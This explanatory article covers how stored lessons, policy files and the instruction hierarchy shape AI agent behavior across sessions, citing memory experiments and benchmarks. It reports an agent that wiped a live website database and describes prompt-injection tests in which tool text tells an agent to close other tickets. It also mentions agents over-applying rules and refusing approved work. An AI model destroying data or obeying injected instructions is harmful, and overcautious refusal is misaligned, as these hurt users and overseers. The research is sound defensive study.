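# Self-Written Lessons and Imposed Rules as Ways to Change an AI Agent's Behavior Durably

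## How written text changes what an agent does in later sessions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can read files, run commands and send messages, and it uses the result of each action to decide what to do next. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools, assembles the text the model reads, and stores whatever should be kept after the work ends. A session is one continuous run of an agent. The model's context is all the text it can read at a given moment.

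When an agent makes a mistake, the people responsible for it usually want the correction to last beyond that session. They could train the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that training sets), but many of them have no access to the weights, so they use text instead. A self-written lesson is a note the agent records in its own words and reads later, as in Reflexion, a 2023 method in which a model reviews its failed attempt in writing before trying again. An imposed rule is an instruction about how to act that someone else writes and the harness loads.

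### Why a session starts without the past

A language model produces its next word, or its next command, from two inputs, the weights and the context. As a formula, the probability of an action *a* is

p(*a* | *c*, *w*)

where *c* is the context and *w* the weights. Ordinary use leaves *w* unchanged. Suppose an agent does some damage on Monday, and on Tuesday a new session opens on the same task with no trace of Monday in its context. Then *c* and *w* are both what they were before the damage, and the agent is exactly as likely to do it again.

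The agent may have seemed to learn during Monday's session. The error messages and the user's complaint were in its context by then and may well have made it more careful for the rest of the day. None of that reaches Tuesday's session unless something carries it over. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani borrows the AI company Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

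Developers mostly chose to build agents that reset after each task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual design as episodic, meaning that the agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns a result and resets. The reset discards what the agent observed, which tool outputs it trusted and which sub-goals it gave up. It also makes safety much easier to reason about, because past sessions can't affect the agent and a designer has to examine only the current prompt and tool calls. Stored text makes safety harder to reason about again, since a note written in March can affect what the agent does in June.

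The size of the context window limits how long an agent can keep its whole transcript instead of starting afresh. Even a window of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) fills up, as Osmani points out, and a model's performance degrades well before the window is full. Harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary so that the session can continue. The summary leaves things out, possibly including important details.

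The remaining option is to store selected text outside the model and retrieve it when the agent needs it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal memory, held in the weights and in the model's temporary states while it runs, from external memory, such as text records and searchable indexes. A developer can also train a lesson into the weights, but external text has the practical advantage that a person can open the file, read it and change a line.

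### The wrong database

This section uses one example throughout. A developer asks an agent to try out a migration, which is a scripted change to a database's structure, on a test copy. The agent finds a database address named TEST_DB_URL in the project's settings, assumes it points to the test copy, and runs the migration. But a colleague had pointed that setting at the live database some weeks earlier, so the migration deletes a live table of customer orders.

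Afterwards the agent might store this note:

> I ran the orders migration on the live database. I thought it was the test copy because the address came from a setting called TEST_DB_URL, and I did not check which database it pointed to. The host name that the server reports shows which database it is, whatever the setting is called.

The developer might instead add one line to a file that the agent loads in every session:

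> Never run a migration on the live database.

The rule against the deletion is short and hard to misread, but applying it correctly depends on knowing whether the table is in the test copy, which is the fact the agent got wrong. An agent that believes it is working on the test copy can read the rule, accept it, and delete the table anyway. The note addresses that false belief, but its value depends on whether the agent found the true cause of its mistake, and a wrong diagnosis can be just as convincing to read.

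Something very close to this happened in July 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, retells a developer's account from Reddit. The developer had connected the model Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. Some Prisma operations need a scratch database to empty and rebuild, and the agent gave Prisma the address of the live database for this purpose. Prisma cleared all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of migrations. Users, reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries disappeared. Two tables were not recreated because the old migrations had never included them. Within minutes the agent stopped, checked, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other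 copies.

### Where the text sits

Lessons can be stored in several places, and the place affects who writes them and when the model reads them. The practices below come from coding agents, especially Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Its manual, *How Claude remembers your project*, is unusually explicit about them.

| Place | What it is | Who normally writes it | When the model reads it |
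|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text that the harness puts ahead of the conversation | The developer of the agent | From the start of every session |
| Policy file | A file of imposed rules, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The user, a team or an IT department | Usually at the start of a session |
| Memory store | Notes that outlast the session, often plain files in a folder | The agent | Partly at the start, partly when the agent opens a file |
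| Skill | A stored package of instructions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task | Developers and users, and increasingly agents | When the user invokes it or the model judges it relevant |

The column of authors shows who usually writes each file, but exceptions are common enough that a file's name is weak evidence of who wrote its contents. Claude Code has a command that makes the model inspect a project and draft the CLAUDE.md file itself. Conversely, when a user types "always use pnpm, not npm" and asks the agent to remember it, the agent stores the user's rule among its own notes. Some memory stores are also read-only for the agent. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an organization-wide store that agents can only read, alongside stores for single users that they can also write to.

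In the database example, the note would normally go into the memory store and the rule into the policy file. A careful team might also write a skill for migrations whose first instruction is to check the host name.

### Four steps from a mistake to a different action

A lesson changes a later session only if someone writes it, it stays in storage, the harness loads it into the context, and the model then follows it. Ding and colleagues divide the life of stored information into ten stages, including validation, audit and rollback. A lesson can take effect without these extra stages, but they bear on whether it is good and whether anyone can undo it.

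Someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can write about it. The agent in the July case noticed within minutes, but if it had never discovered which database it was working on, it would have had nothing to record. Even a noticed mistake may go unrecorded, because Claude Code saves a note only when the model decides the information would be useful in a future conversation. For imposed rules, a person makes the same judgment. Anthropic recommends adding to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, which is reasonable for code formatting but too late for a mistake as serious as deleting a table.

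A stored lesson may not last, because the agent can usually change its own files. The commands in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a component that developers can build into their own agents, let the model create, edit, rename and delete notes, and deleting a folder removes everything inside it. The same guide advises developers to consider clearing out files that have gone unread for a long time, and a lesson about a rare accident is that kind of file. Lessons can also be lost more subtly through consolidation, in which a model merges or shortens stored notes to keep them orderly. Ding and colleagues warn that this can drop the one identifier or date that a later action needs. If the note about the database shrinks to "be careful with migrations", most of the lesson is lost even though the file remains. Claude Code keeps the agent's notes on one machine, so an agent that works on the same project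 from a colleague's laptop starts without them, whereas a team can share its policy file along with the code.

Stored text has no effect until the harness or the agent brings it into the context, and the two example texts are loaded differently. Claude Code loads the main CLAUDE.md file in full at the start of each session. It loads only an index file from the agent's own notes, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. Longer notes are in separate files that the agent opens when it thinks it needs them. The agent in the example thought it was doing a routine test, so it had little reason to look for a file about accidents with live databases. The memory tool addresses this problem by adding a line in capital letters to the system prompt that orders the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else.

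Rules can also fail to reach the agent's context. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md but not AGENTS.md, which many other coding agents use, so a rule that a team puts only in AGENTS.md won't load unless a CLAUDE.md imports it. A team can tie a rule to certain files, such as everything in the migrations folder, so that it loads when the agent reads one of them. But the rule won't load if the agent runs the migration command without opening any of those files. After compaction in the middle of a session, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may be lost.

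Then the model has to follow what it has read. Both kinds of text reach the model as context, and Anthropic says this does not guarantee strict compliance. Specific instructions work better than vague ones. Files longer than 200 lines take up more of the context, and the model may follow them less reliably. If two rules contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily, although developers train models to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. The rule in the example can also fail, as described earlier, when the model follows it in good faith but is mistaken about where it is.

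A lesson must pass all four steps to change what the agent does, so small losses at each step add up. If a lesson had a 90 percent chance of passing each step, given that it had passed the one before, it would pass all four about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). A second accident doesn't reveal which step failed. A developer may conclude that the agent ignores its notes when the note never loaded. Claude Code has a command that lists the instruction files a session has loaded, so a user can at least check whether the agent had the note.

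Written text alone is not a sufficient safeguard where repeating a mistake would do serious harm. A hook, which is a command the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as before each tool use, can block an action whatever the model decides. Antipov reports similar recommendations for databases: separate test copies, read-only access by default, and human confirmation before any command that deletes data or changes the structure. These measures limit what the agent can do, while lessons and rules are for the much larger set of situations where it has to be able to act and should choose well.

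### Persistence, generalization and drift

Three questions apply to both the note and the rule. The first is whether the text persists, meaning that it still changes behavior when the same kind of situation returns in a later session. The test for the database example is to give the agent another migration next month, with another misleading setting, and see whether it checks the address.

Written text generalizes if the agent also acts correctly in situations unlike the first. In the July case, the agent had run a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure. An agent might not count that as running a migration, and then the rule against migrations on live databases wouldn't stop it. The point about checking where an address leads would apply directly. Generalizing correctly also means not applying a lesson where it doesn't fit. Live databases sometimes need migrations,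 and an agent that takes the rule literally will refuse one that the whole team has approved.

An agent's behavior may drift, meaning that it changes gradually without the people responsible having chosen the change. Each edit can look sensible when it is made, but an agent that adds a warning after every small mishap might end up asking permission for everything, and a team that keeps adding exceptions to its rule might end up with no rule.

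These questions matter more now that agents work for long periods on people's own accounts. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that wake when an event arrives, work for a while, save information about that work and go back to sleep, repeating this cycle indefinitely. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2, 2026) announces the extension of the company's personal assistants, which take on ongoing responsibilities and learn a user's preferences, to Plus subscribers worldwide. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that these assistants can now sign in to websites with stored passwords. If such an agent stores a wrong lesson about when it needs to ask, it may act on that lesson each time it wakes, while logged in as its user.

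## Lessons that agents write for themselves

Most early tests of self-written lessons used small games and question sets where a program could check whether the agent had succeeded. The best-known method from that period is Reflexion, in which the agent retries a single task.

### Trying the same task again

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, split the agent into an actor, which attempts the task, an evaluator, which judges the attempt, and a self-reflection model, which explains what went wrong. Language models do the acting and the explaining. The evaluator can be a language model too, but it can also be a fixed rule or a set of software tests. The loop runs like this:

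1. The actor attempts the task and leaves a trajectory, τ, which is the record of its actions and of what it observed.
2. The evaluator *E* gives the trajectory a score, *r* = *E*(τ), often just pass or fail.
3. If the attempt passed, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the self-reflection model reads τ, *r* and any earlier reflections, and writes a short text about the mistake and what to do instead.
5. The harness adds this text to the agent's memory. The memory holds only one to three reflections, so the oldest drops out when it is full.
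6. The harness puts the environment back into its starting state, and the actor tries again with the reflections in its context.

Each failure changes only the context, not the weights. Step 4 is the hardest because the model has to work out which of perhaps thirty actions caused the failure that the evaluator reported. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit assignment problem.

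One agent usefully diagnosed its own failure in AlfWorld, a collection of simulated households that an agent explores by typing commands. Its task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found the mug on desk 1, where a lamp also stood, and picked it up. Then it walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and planned to start there. On the second attempt it went to desk 1 and succeeded within three commands.

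The reflection helped only because the agent correctly noted where the lamp was, which was a fact about that one room. Its advice about the order of the search sounds more like a general lesson, but it had no effect, because the agent took the mug first again on the second attempt.

The agent that wrote reflections between attempts completed 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks over twelve rounds. A comparison agent that retried without writing anything stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Many of its failures came from acting as if it held an object it had never picked up, an error that reflection almost eliminated.

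Shinn and colleagues also tested the method on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on programming problems. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

| Test | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, agent searches Wikipedia | 39 | 51 |
| HotPotQA, agent receives the relevant text | 68 | 80 |
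| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, the 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| 40 hard LeetCode problems, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

On HotPotQA, the agents without reflection also got further attempts, but they never solved a question they had failed the first time. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the gains from reflection there.

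Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, tested whether the agent needs to write an explanation of its failure or only needs to see the failure. On HotPotQA, an agent that reread its last failed trajectory did better than one that started fresh, and adding a written reflection gained another 8 points. On the hard Rust problems, an agent that saw which tests had failed but didn't write an explanation solved 60 percent, the same as plain GPT-4, while the full method solved 68 percent. That difference is only four problems out of 50, but it agrees with the HotPotQA result. The simplest reading I know of is that putting the cause into words helped the model act on it.

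The method failed on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find products that match a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. They think the task required more varied exploration than the agent could manage. Reflection also didn't help a weaker model, starchat-beta, which solved 26 percent of HumanEval problems with or without it, so in 2023 useful self-correction seemed to require a fairly strong model.

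All of these results come from repeating an identical task. When the AlfWorld agent tried again, the mug and the lamp were back where they had been, so a note about desk 1 was enough to guide it. Nobody tested whether the agent's old reflections helped in a different household, or in the same one after its memory had filled with other things. Agents may also not have the reset in step 6 outside these tests. In the example of the wrong database, a Reflexion agent would have found the orders table restored before its second attempt.

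### Lessons meant for other tasks

Several methods then tried to get more use out of each reflection. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues populated a small simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model. Each character kept a log of its observations, and the model rated every entry for importance. When the ratings of recent entries together passed a threshold, the model generated a few broad questions about them, retrieved relevant entries and wrote conclusions, citing the entries that supported them. For example, a character might conclude that a neighbor is devoted to research. These reflections last as long as the character does and can influence any later conversation. They are triggered by importance, whereas reflections in Reflexion are triggered by failure. Park and colleagues tested whether the characters behaved believably, not whether reflection made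 them better at a task.

ExpeL, which Zhao and colleagues also published in 2023, keeps and revises a list of general insights. The agent works through a set of practice tasks, with retries as in Reflexion. A model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task and looks for patterns across successes. It uses what it finds to add an insight to the list, edit one, or vote for or against one. Each new insight starts with a count of two, which rises when the model edits or votes for the insight and falls when the model votes against it. The insight is removed if its count reaches zero. On new tasks, the agent gets the list, some similar past successes and a single attempt.

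The voting can remove a bad lesson from memory, whereas Reflexion dropped a lesson only when other lessons displaced it. But the voter is a language model reading transcripts, so a high count means that the model kept finding an insight plausible, not that agents did better when they followed it. Agentic Context Engineering, a 2025 method, also keeps a list of separate entries and updates them one at a time.

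*Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) turns reflections into short rules in a fixed, logic-like format. After a failed task, the model analyzes what happened and extracts corrective rules. At each later step, the agent retrieves the rules that seem relevant. The introduction describes confidence weights that would let an agent trust some rules more than others, but the update procedure only adds rules, and the paper lists confidence weighting as future work.

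They ran the method on AlfWorld with the open model Qwen3-32B, using 60 tasks for practice and 74 others for the test. Their agent solved all the practice tasks by the third round, while Reflexion reached 88.3 percent after five. On the test tasks, their agent used rules it had written about other tasks and solved 87.8 percent at the first attempt. Reflexion reached 86.9 percent after six rounds of attempts on the test tasks themselves.

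So the rules saved the agent a lot of retrying. It is harder to say how much they added, because the comparison doesn't include the same model on the 74 tasks with no memory. AlfWorld households also closely resemble one another, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so a rule learned in one kitchen is likely to fit the next. Their best result, 91.4 percent, came from adding a check that rejects any action violating constraints set by the environment or a user. That check works like a hook in Claude Code rather than a lesson the agent learned.

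A lesson meant to cover many tasks has to be more general than "the lamp is on desk 1", and this generality has a drawback. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured it. The agent answered 250 practice questions for each data set. A critic, usually the same model in a different role, then saw the correct answer and wrote a three-part critique. The first part restated the correct answer and judged the agent's response, the second explained the particular case, and the third drew a broader insight for similar questions.

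Hassell and colleagues stored the critiques in two ways. Episodic memory keeps each critique with its original question, and the agent sees the five cases most similar to the new one. Semantic memory summarizes all the critiques, typically as a bulleted list of advice. The fair comparison is with an agent that sees five similar questions and their correct answers but no critiques, since it has the same information about the correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models and tasks when each model critiqued itself.

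| Model and task | No memory | Similar cases with answers | Similar cases with critiques | Summary of critiques only | Cases, critiques and summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, predicting anime preferences | 47.9 | 51.1 | 54.4 | 48.8 | 61.7 |
| o4-mini, predicting anime preferences | 51.1 | 63.9 | 68.1 | 48.9 | 68.3 |
| o4-mini, sorting items by several conditions | 87.6 | 90.0 | 80.8 | 69.6 | 90.4 |
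| Llama 3.1 8B, sorting items by several conditions | 42.8 | 78.4 | 89.2 | 23.2 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifying cited medical papers | 83.6 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 84.0 | 62.4 |

Critiques attached to cases beat the summaries in 12 of 14 comparisons across the two OpenAI models and seven data sets. On the sorting task, o4-mini scored 18 points lower with its own summarized advice than with no memory. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 23.2 percent on a question with four options, about what guessing would give. Hassell and colleagues suspect that the summaries were too general, or full of statements that were true but uninformative. One of their sample critiques has this problem even without summarizing. After the agent wrongly answered that short-term use of a stomach-acid drug makes symptoms rebound, the broader insight it received was roughly that different classes of drug have different properties.

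Which tasks the critiques helped with depended on the model. The two OpenAI models gained mainly on tasks about one person's taste in games, anime or films, which they couldn't have known already, and gained little or nothing on the fact-oriented tasks. The open models showed the reverse pattern, gaining most on sorting items and identifying cited papers. The paper's headline gain of 24.8 points came on the sorting task, when a weaker model, Mixtral 8x22B, used critiques written by o4-mini. The largest gain that any open model got from its own critiques was 13.2 points, on identifying cited papers. A better critique writer may therefore help more than a better memory format. The benchmark SkillsBench is also relevant to this question because it compares skills written by people with skills written by models.

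### What newer models choose to write down

The models in those experiments are now old, and they followed a fixed procedure that determined when they reflected. A current agent usually has a folder and decides for itself what to save there. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 6, 2026) starts from the problem that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

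*会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes an experiment that used a database task from Continual Learning Bench, a test of whether agents improve with experience. Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it sees the correct one and may write a note. Each question starts a new session, and only the memory folder carries over. Unlike Reflexion, this experiment tests lessons across sessions and on questions the agent hasn't seen, although all the questions concern the same database.

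Memory substantially raised the newest models' average scores. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 0.655 without memory to 0.838 with it, and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833, according to 박정환's Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026).

According to 机器之心, the notes changed from one model to the next. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why it had been wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into a reference document and began marking which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to go from recording a failure to guessing its cause, testing the guess and writing a rule for future questions. Most of its entries also included the evidence for the rule. Without that evidence, it would be hard to tell a tested rule from a guess in a later session.

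In a second experiment, models played the video game *Pokémon Red*, which takes many thousands of steps and marks progress with badges. Anthropic compared the memory folders of an older model, Sonnet 3.7, and a newer one, Fable 5, after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files in 225 folders and had won one badge, while Fable 5 had 10 files and had won four. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) puts the amount of text at about 978,000 characters for Sonnet 3.7 and 43,400 for Fable 5.

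Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it met. These records kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more effort maintaining them. At one point it started a fourth main memory folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game. Fable 5 kept plans, routes and rules it had worked out, along with a single overview file for current goals. It left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position.

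Fable 5 is a far more capable model and would probably have played better with the same folder, so it would be a mistake to credit the three extra badges to tidier notes. The comparison does show that recording everything leaves fewer steps for play, since 17 steps went to filing.

Even the better notes can claim too much. Fable 5 threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, and all of them failed. It later wrote that after three or more failures it should change the rhythm of its button presses, and that doing so had worked immediately. The change may have helped, but any throw has some chance of success, so one catch is weak evidence for the rule.

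Anthropic also tested how much instruction the models need. Strong models only needed to be told that a memory folder existed. More specific rules could hurt performance. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of their gains from memory when told to record only failures. This result fits poorly with the idea that an agent learns mainly from its mistakes. On the database task, confirmed answers and working queries are also useful later, and the rule kept them out of the notes.

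Sonnet 4.6, an older model and not the one with 413 files, did need to be told to use its notes. It read them before answering less than half the time and often left its guesses untested. Anthropic added an instruction to read the memory files first and then explicitly test its hypotheses, and the score almost doubled. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports what appears to be the same result as a rise from 0.364 to 0.641. Sonnet 5 read its notes first nine times out of ten without any such instruction. Part of what looks like poor memory in an older model is thus a failure to open the file, and one imposed rule about using notes can fix much of it. Lorica concludes that developers should revisit their memory instructions whenever they change models.

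### When the agent misjudges its own failure

In all these experiments, the agent received a signal that it had failed, and the quality of its lessons depended on that signal. The Reflexion programming agent had to produce the signal itself. It wrote up to six tests for each problem, ran its program against them and reflected if any test failed.

The agent's own tests could be wrong in two ways. If a faulty program passes, the agent submits it and never writes a lesson. This is why Reflexion lowered the score on MBPP in Python. There, 16.3 percent of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval, where the method did so well. If a correct program fails, the agent writes an explanation of a mistake it didn't make. Of the Python programs that the tests rejected, 40 percent were correct on HumanEval and 59 percent on MBPP.

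Shinn and colleagues consider a false alarm less harmful than a premature submission, because the agent may notice that the test is wrong and keep its program, but it can't take back a submission. I'd expect false alarms to do more harm when lessons outlast the task, because the explanation of an imaginary mistake would stay in memory and the agent would apply it to correct programs.

On the 50 hard Rust problems, an agent that reflected without any tests solved 52 percent, while plain GPT-4 solved 60 percent without reflecting. The agent couldn't tell when a program was already right, so it kept editing and broke some that had worked.

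Knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee a right explanation either. Hassell and colleagues found that their critics sometimes wrote critiques defending a mistaken belief even after seeing the correct answer. They therefore required each critique to open by restating that answer. This reduced the problem noticeably, but it depends on having a correct answer, which an agent at work seldom does. The server won't report that a migration has run on the wrong database, and if the orders table is rarely used, days may pass before anyone complains.

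The *Pokémon* experiment produced a clear case of mistaken self-diagnosis. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as its landmark, and at some point it wrongly noted that the building was on the east side of the mountain instead of the west. When it left the building, Claude concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded Mt. Moon as finished.

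A few steps later, Claude went over the ledge. It tried to explain this sign that something was wrong, but its navigation tool didn't show the ledge and, according to its notes, it was east of the mountain. It decided that it had walked too far west, which fitted everything it believed. It went over the ledge three times, wrote that it should stop, and continued only because the experimental setup sent an automatic reply. It then retreated to an earlier town and never reached the next city, Cerulean.

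In both the mug and the mountain examples, the agent noticed a failure and gave a sensible account of it. The AlfWorld agent had seen the lamp on desk 1, so its record contained the fact it needed. Claude, however, reasoned from an earlier note that was false, and took each new failure as evidence for the wrong conclusion. An agent that relies on a false note can go on to write more of them.

### Checking notes against the record

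Anthropic's remedy, which it calls dreaming, is to have a model reread the notes when the agent isn't busy. The company released the feature as a research preview in May 2026. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and curates the memories. The important difference from ordinary note-taking is that the reviewing model has the transcripts, so it can compare the agent's notes with what happened, including the session's outcome.

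This worked in the Mt. Moon case. Anthropic ran dreaming on the folder that contained the false location. The reviewing model compared the notes with the session records, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, Claude walked back to the mountain, crossed it and reached Cerulean City.

That is one mistake in one game, and it was easier to correct this way because the record contained the building's true location. Dreaming can't supply facts that nobody observed. In the database example, a reviewer could work out why the migration went wrong if Monday's transcript includes the server's host name. If the agent never asked for the host name, the reviewer has only the same misleading setting that the agent had.

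Dreaming can also reorganize what an agent knows. In one experiment, Claude built a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 internal files of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Using only the wiki, Claude met 13 percent of the grading criteria on 25 questions after 2 dreaming sessions and 48 percent after 128. It met 53 percent with plain search through the files and 61 percent with search and the wiki together. Such wikis hold knowledge about documents more than lessons about conduct, but they show when offline review helps and what drawbacks it has. On legal questions that mostly required several documents, Claude scored 87 percent with the wiki and 73 percent with search. The wiki did not clearly help on a task where single documents held the answers. In one case, Claude turned ten documents into a wiki 1.77 times their size.

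In another of the legal tasks, several agents summarizing contracts in a shared table kept overwriting one another, so the resulting brief covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic had Claude reflect on the failure, propose new instructions for building the wiki, and build it again. The revised instructions gave each contract its own page, written by one agent, with the terms quoted word for word. Lorica reports that the rebuilt version captured all 57 facts. As in Reflexion, the agent wrote its lesson after a failure and then retried the same task. Claude also had a list of scored facts to learn from.

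It is disputed whether strong models need any of this. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, published by the company Hatchery on December 2, Kumar (2026) argues for keeping a complete log of the agent's actions and letting the agent search it when a question comes up. Kumar reports that this matched or beat specialized memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming added nothing over the logs for strong models. The Mt. Moon case makes the argument somewhat appealing, because a log can't contain a misdiagnosis in the way a note can, unless it includes the agent's own reasoning, and an agent that searches later knows what it is looking for.

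On software tasks, though, the engineer theahura (2026) found in *Agentics* that agents did not benefit from searching their past transcripts if they had other sources of context. Automatically extracting lessons from the transcripts didn't help much either unless a person took part. These findings deserve some weight because theahura's company had built a product on the opposite belief. They may be compatible with the results from memory benchmarks, which tend to test for information found only in past conversations, whereas most of what an agent needs to know in a software project is already in the code. A lesson such as the one about the misleading database setting falls somewhere between, since the code shows the setting's name but only the session shows what happened when the agent trusted that name.

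## Rules that other people write for an agent

A developer who adds "Never run a migration on the live database" to a policy file doesn't depend on the agent to diagnose its own mistake. The rule can change the agent's behavior in the next session if the harness loads it and the model follows it. Models follow rules because of how their developers trained them.

### Where obedience comes from

A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a list of rules by adding more rules to the list. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes two steps that changed this. The first was instruction tuning, which trains a model further on many tasks, each described in plain language. FLAN, a model with 137 billion weights, was trained on more than 60 such tasks and then beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of types it hadn't seen in training. For the second step, OpenAI had people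 write examples of good behavior and rate the model's answers, then used those ratings as a reward in training. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion.

This training makes a model inclined to follow instructions, but it doesn't determine whose instructions the model should follow. An agent also reads web pages, emails and command output, any of which can contain text phrased as an instruction. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source. The harness labels every message with a role, and *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's ranking, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and tool. The model provider writes the system message, the application's maker writes the developer message, and a tool message contains a tool's output.

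They define the ranking as a procedure. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that the *i*-th role's instructions allow, counting from the top. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set contains anything, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

Each role can narrow the choices that the roles above it left open, but it can't allow anything they ruled out. If the developer message forbids migrations on the live database and a user asks for one, the model can't satisfy both, so it should ignore the user's request. If the user asks for a migration on the test copy, the request doesn't conflict with the developer message, and the model should follow both.

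To train this behavior into GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues used simple tasks that a short Python program can grade, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. A second model, acting as the attacker, wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, then revised it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when it followed the higher-ranked rule. A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing everything, so some tasks included harmless requests that only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure.

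After the training, average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks as they went rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. The model's score on handling conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86 percent. The training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against the older model o1 fell from 71 to 66 percent.

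A policy file takes its rank in this order from the message that carries it, and *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that harnesses differ in how they embed the file. When an agent opens one of its own notes with a tool, the note arrives as tool output, which has the lowest rank. This matters only if the note conflicts with something else, but it gives an imposed rule an advantage over a self-written lesson, regardless of which is right.

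The role also doesn't settle whether a piece of text is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organization. The same email can be plain information in one conversation but amount to a request to send those details out in another, so the model has to recognize the request before it can rank it.

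### How well the ranking holds

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured this for 32 model configurations. They wrote 2,323 scenarios in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked requirement, and ran each one five times. In some, the user asks the model to break a system rule. In others, the user sets an ordinary task and a tool returns an unauthorized instruction, for example a support ticket description with text directing the agent to close other tickets. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranked requirement.

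| What the higher-ranked requirement concerns | System against user | User against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8 | not tested |
| Arguments and targets of a tool call | 91.5 | 76.7 |
| Language, wording and format | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| Which tools the agent may use | 71.0 | 77.7 |
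| The user's goal and required steps | not tested | 66.6 |
| Average | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Without a conflict, the models passed 96.6 percent of the control tasks for system rules and 98.3 percent of the control tasks with tools, so most of the failures come from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

The averages cover models that performed very differently, with overall scores from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction hidden in tool text, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4 percent of them. Both companies have since released newer models, but a team that runs its agent on a cheaper or older model can't assume that the ranking will hold for that model.

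Models also followed a system rule less often when it restricted them more broadly. They kept a ban on one particular tool 89.5 percent of the time and a ban on all tools 53.2 percent of the time. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 percent. When McCauley and colleagues also prescribed the exact refusal to give, average compliance fell to 85.0 percent. To pass, models then had to both keep the rule and give that refusal, so the drop doesn't show that they broke the original rule more often.

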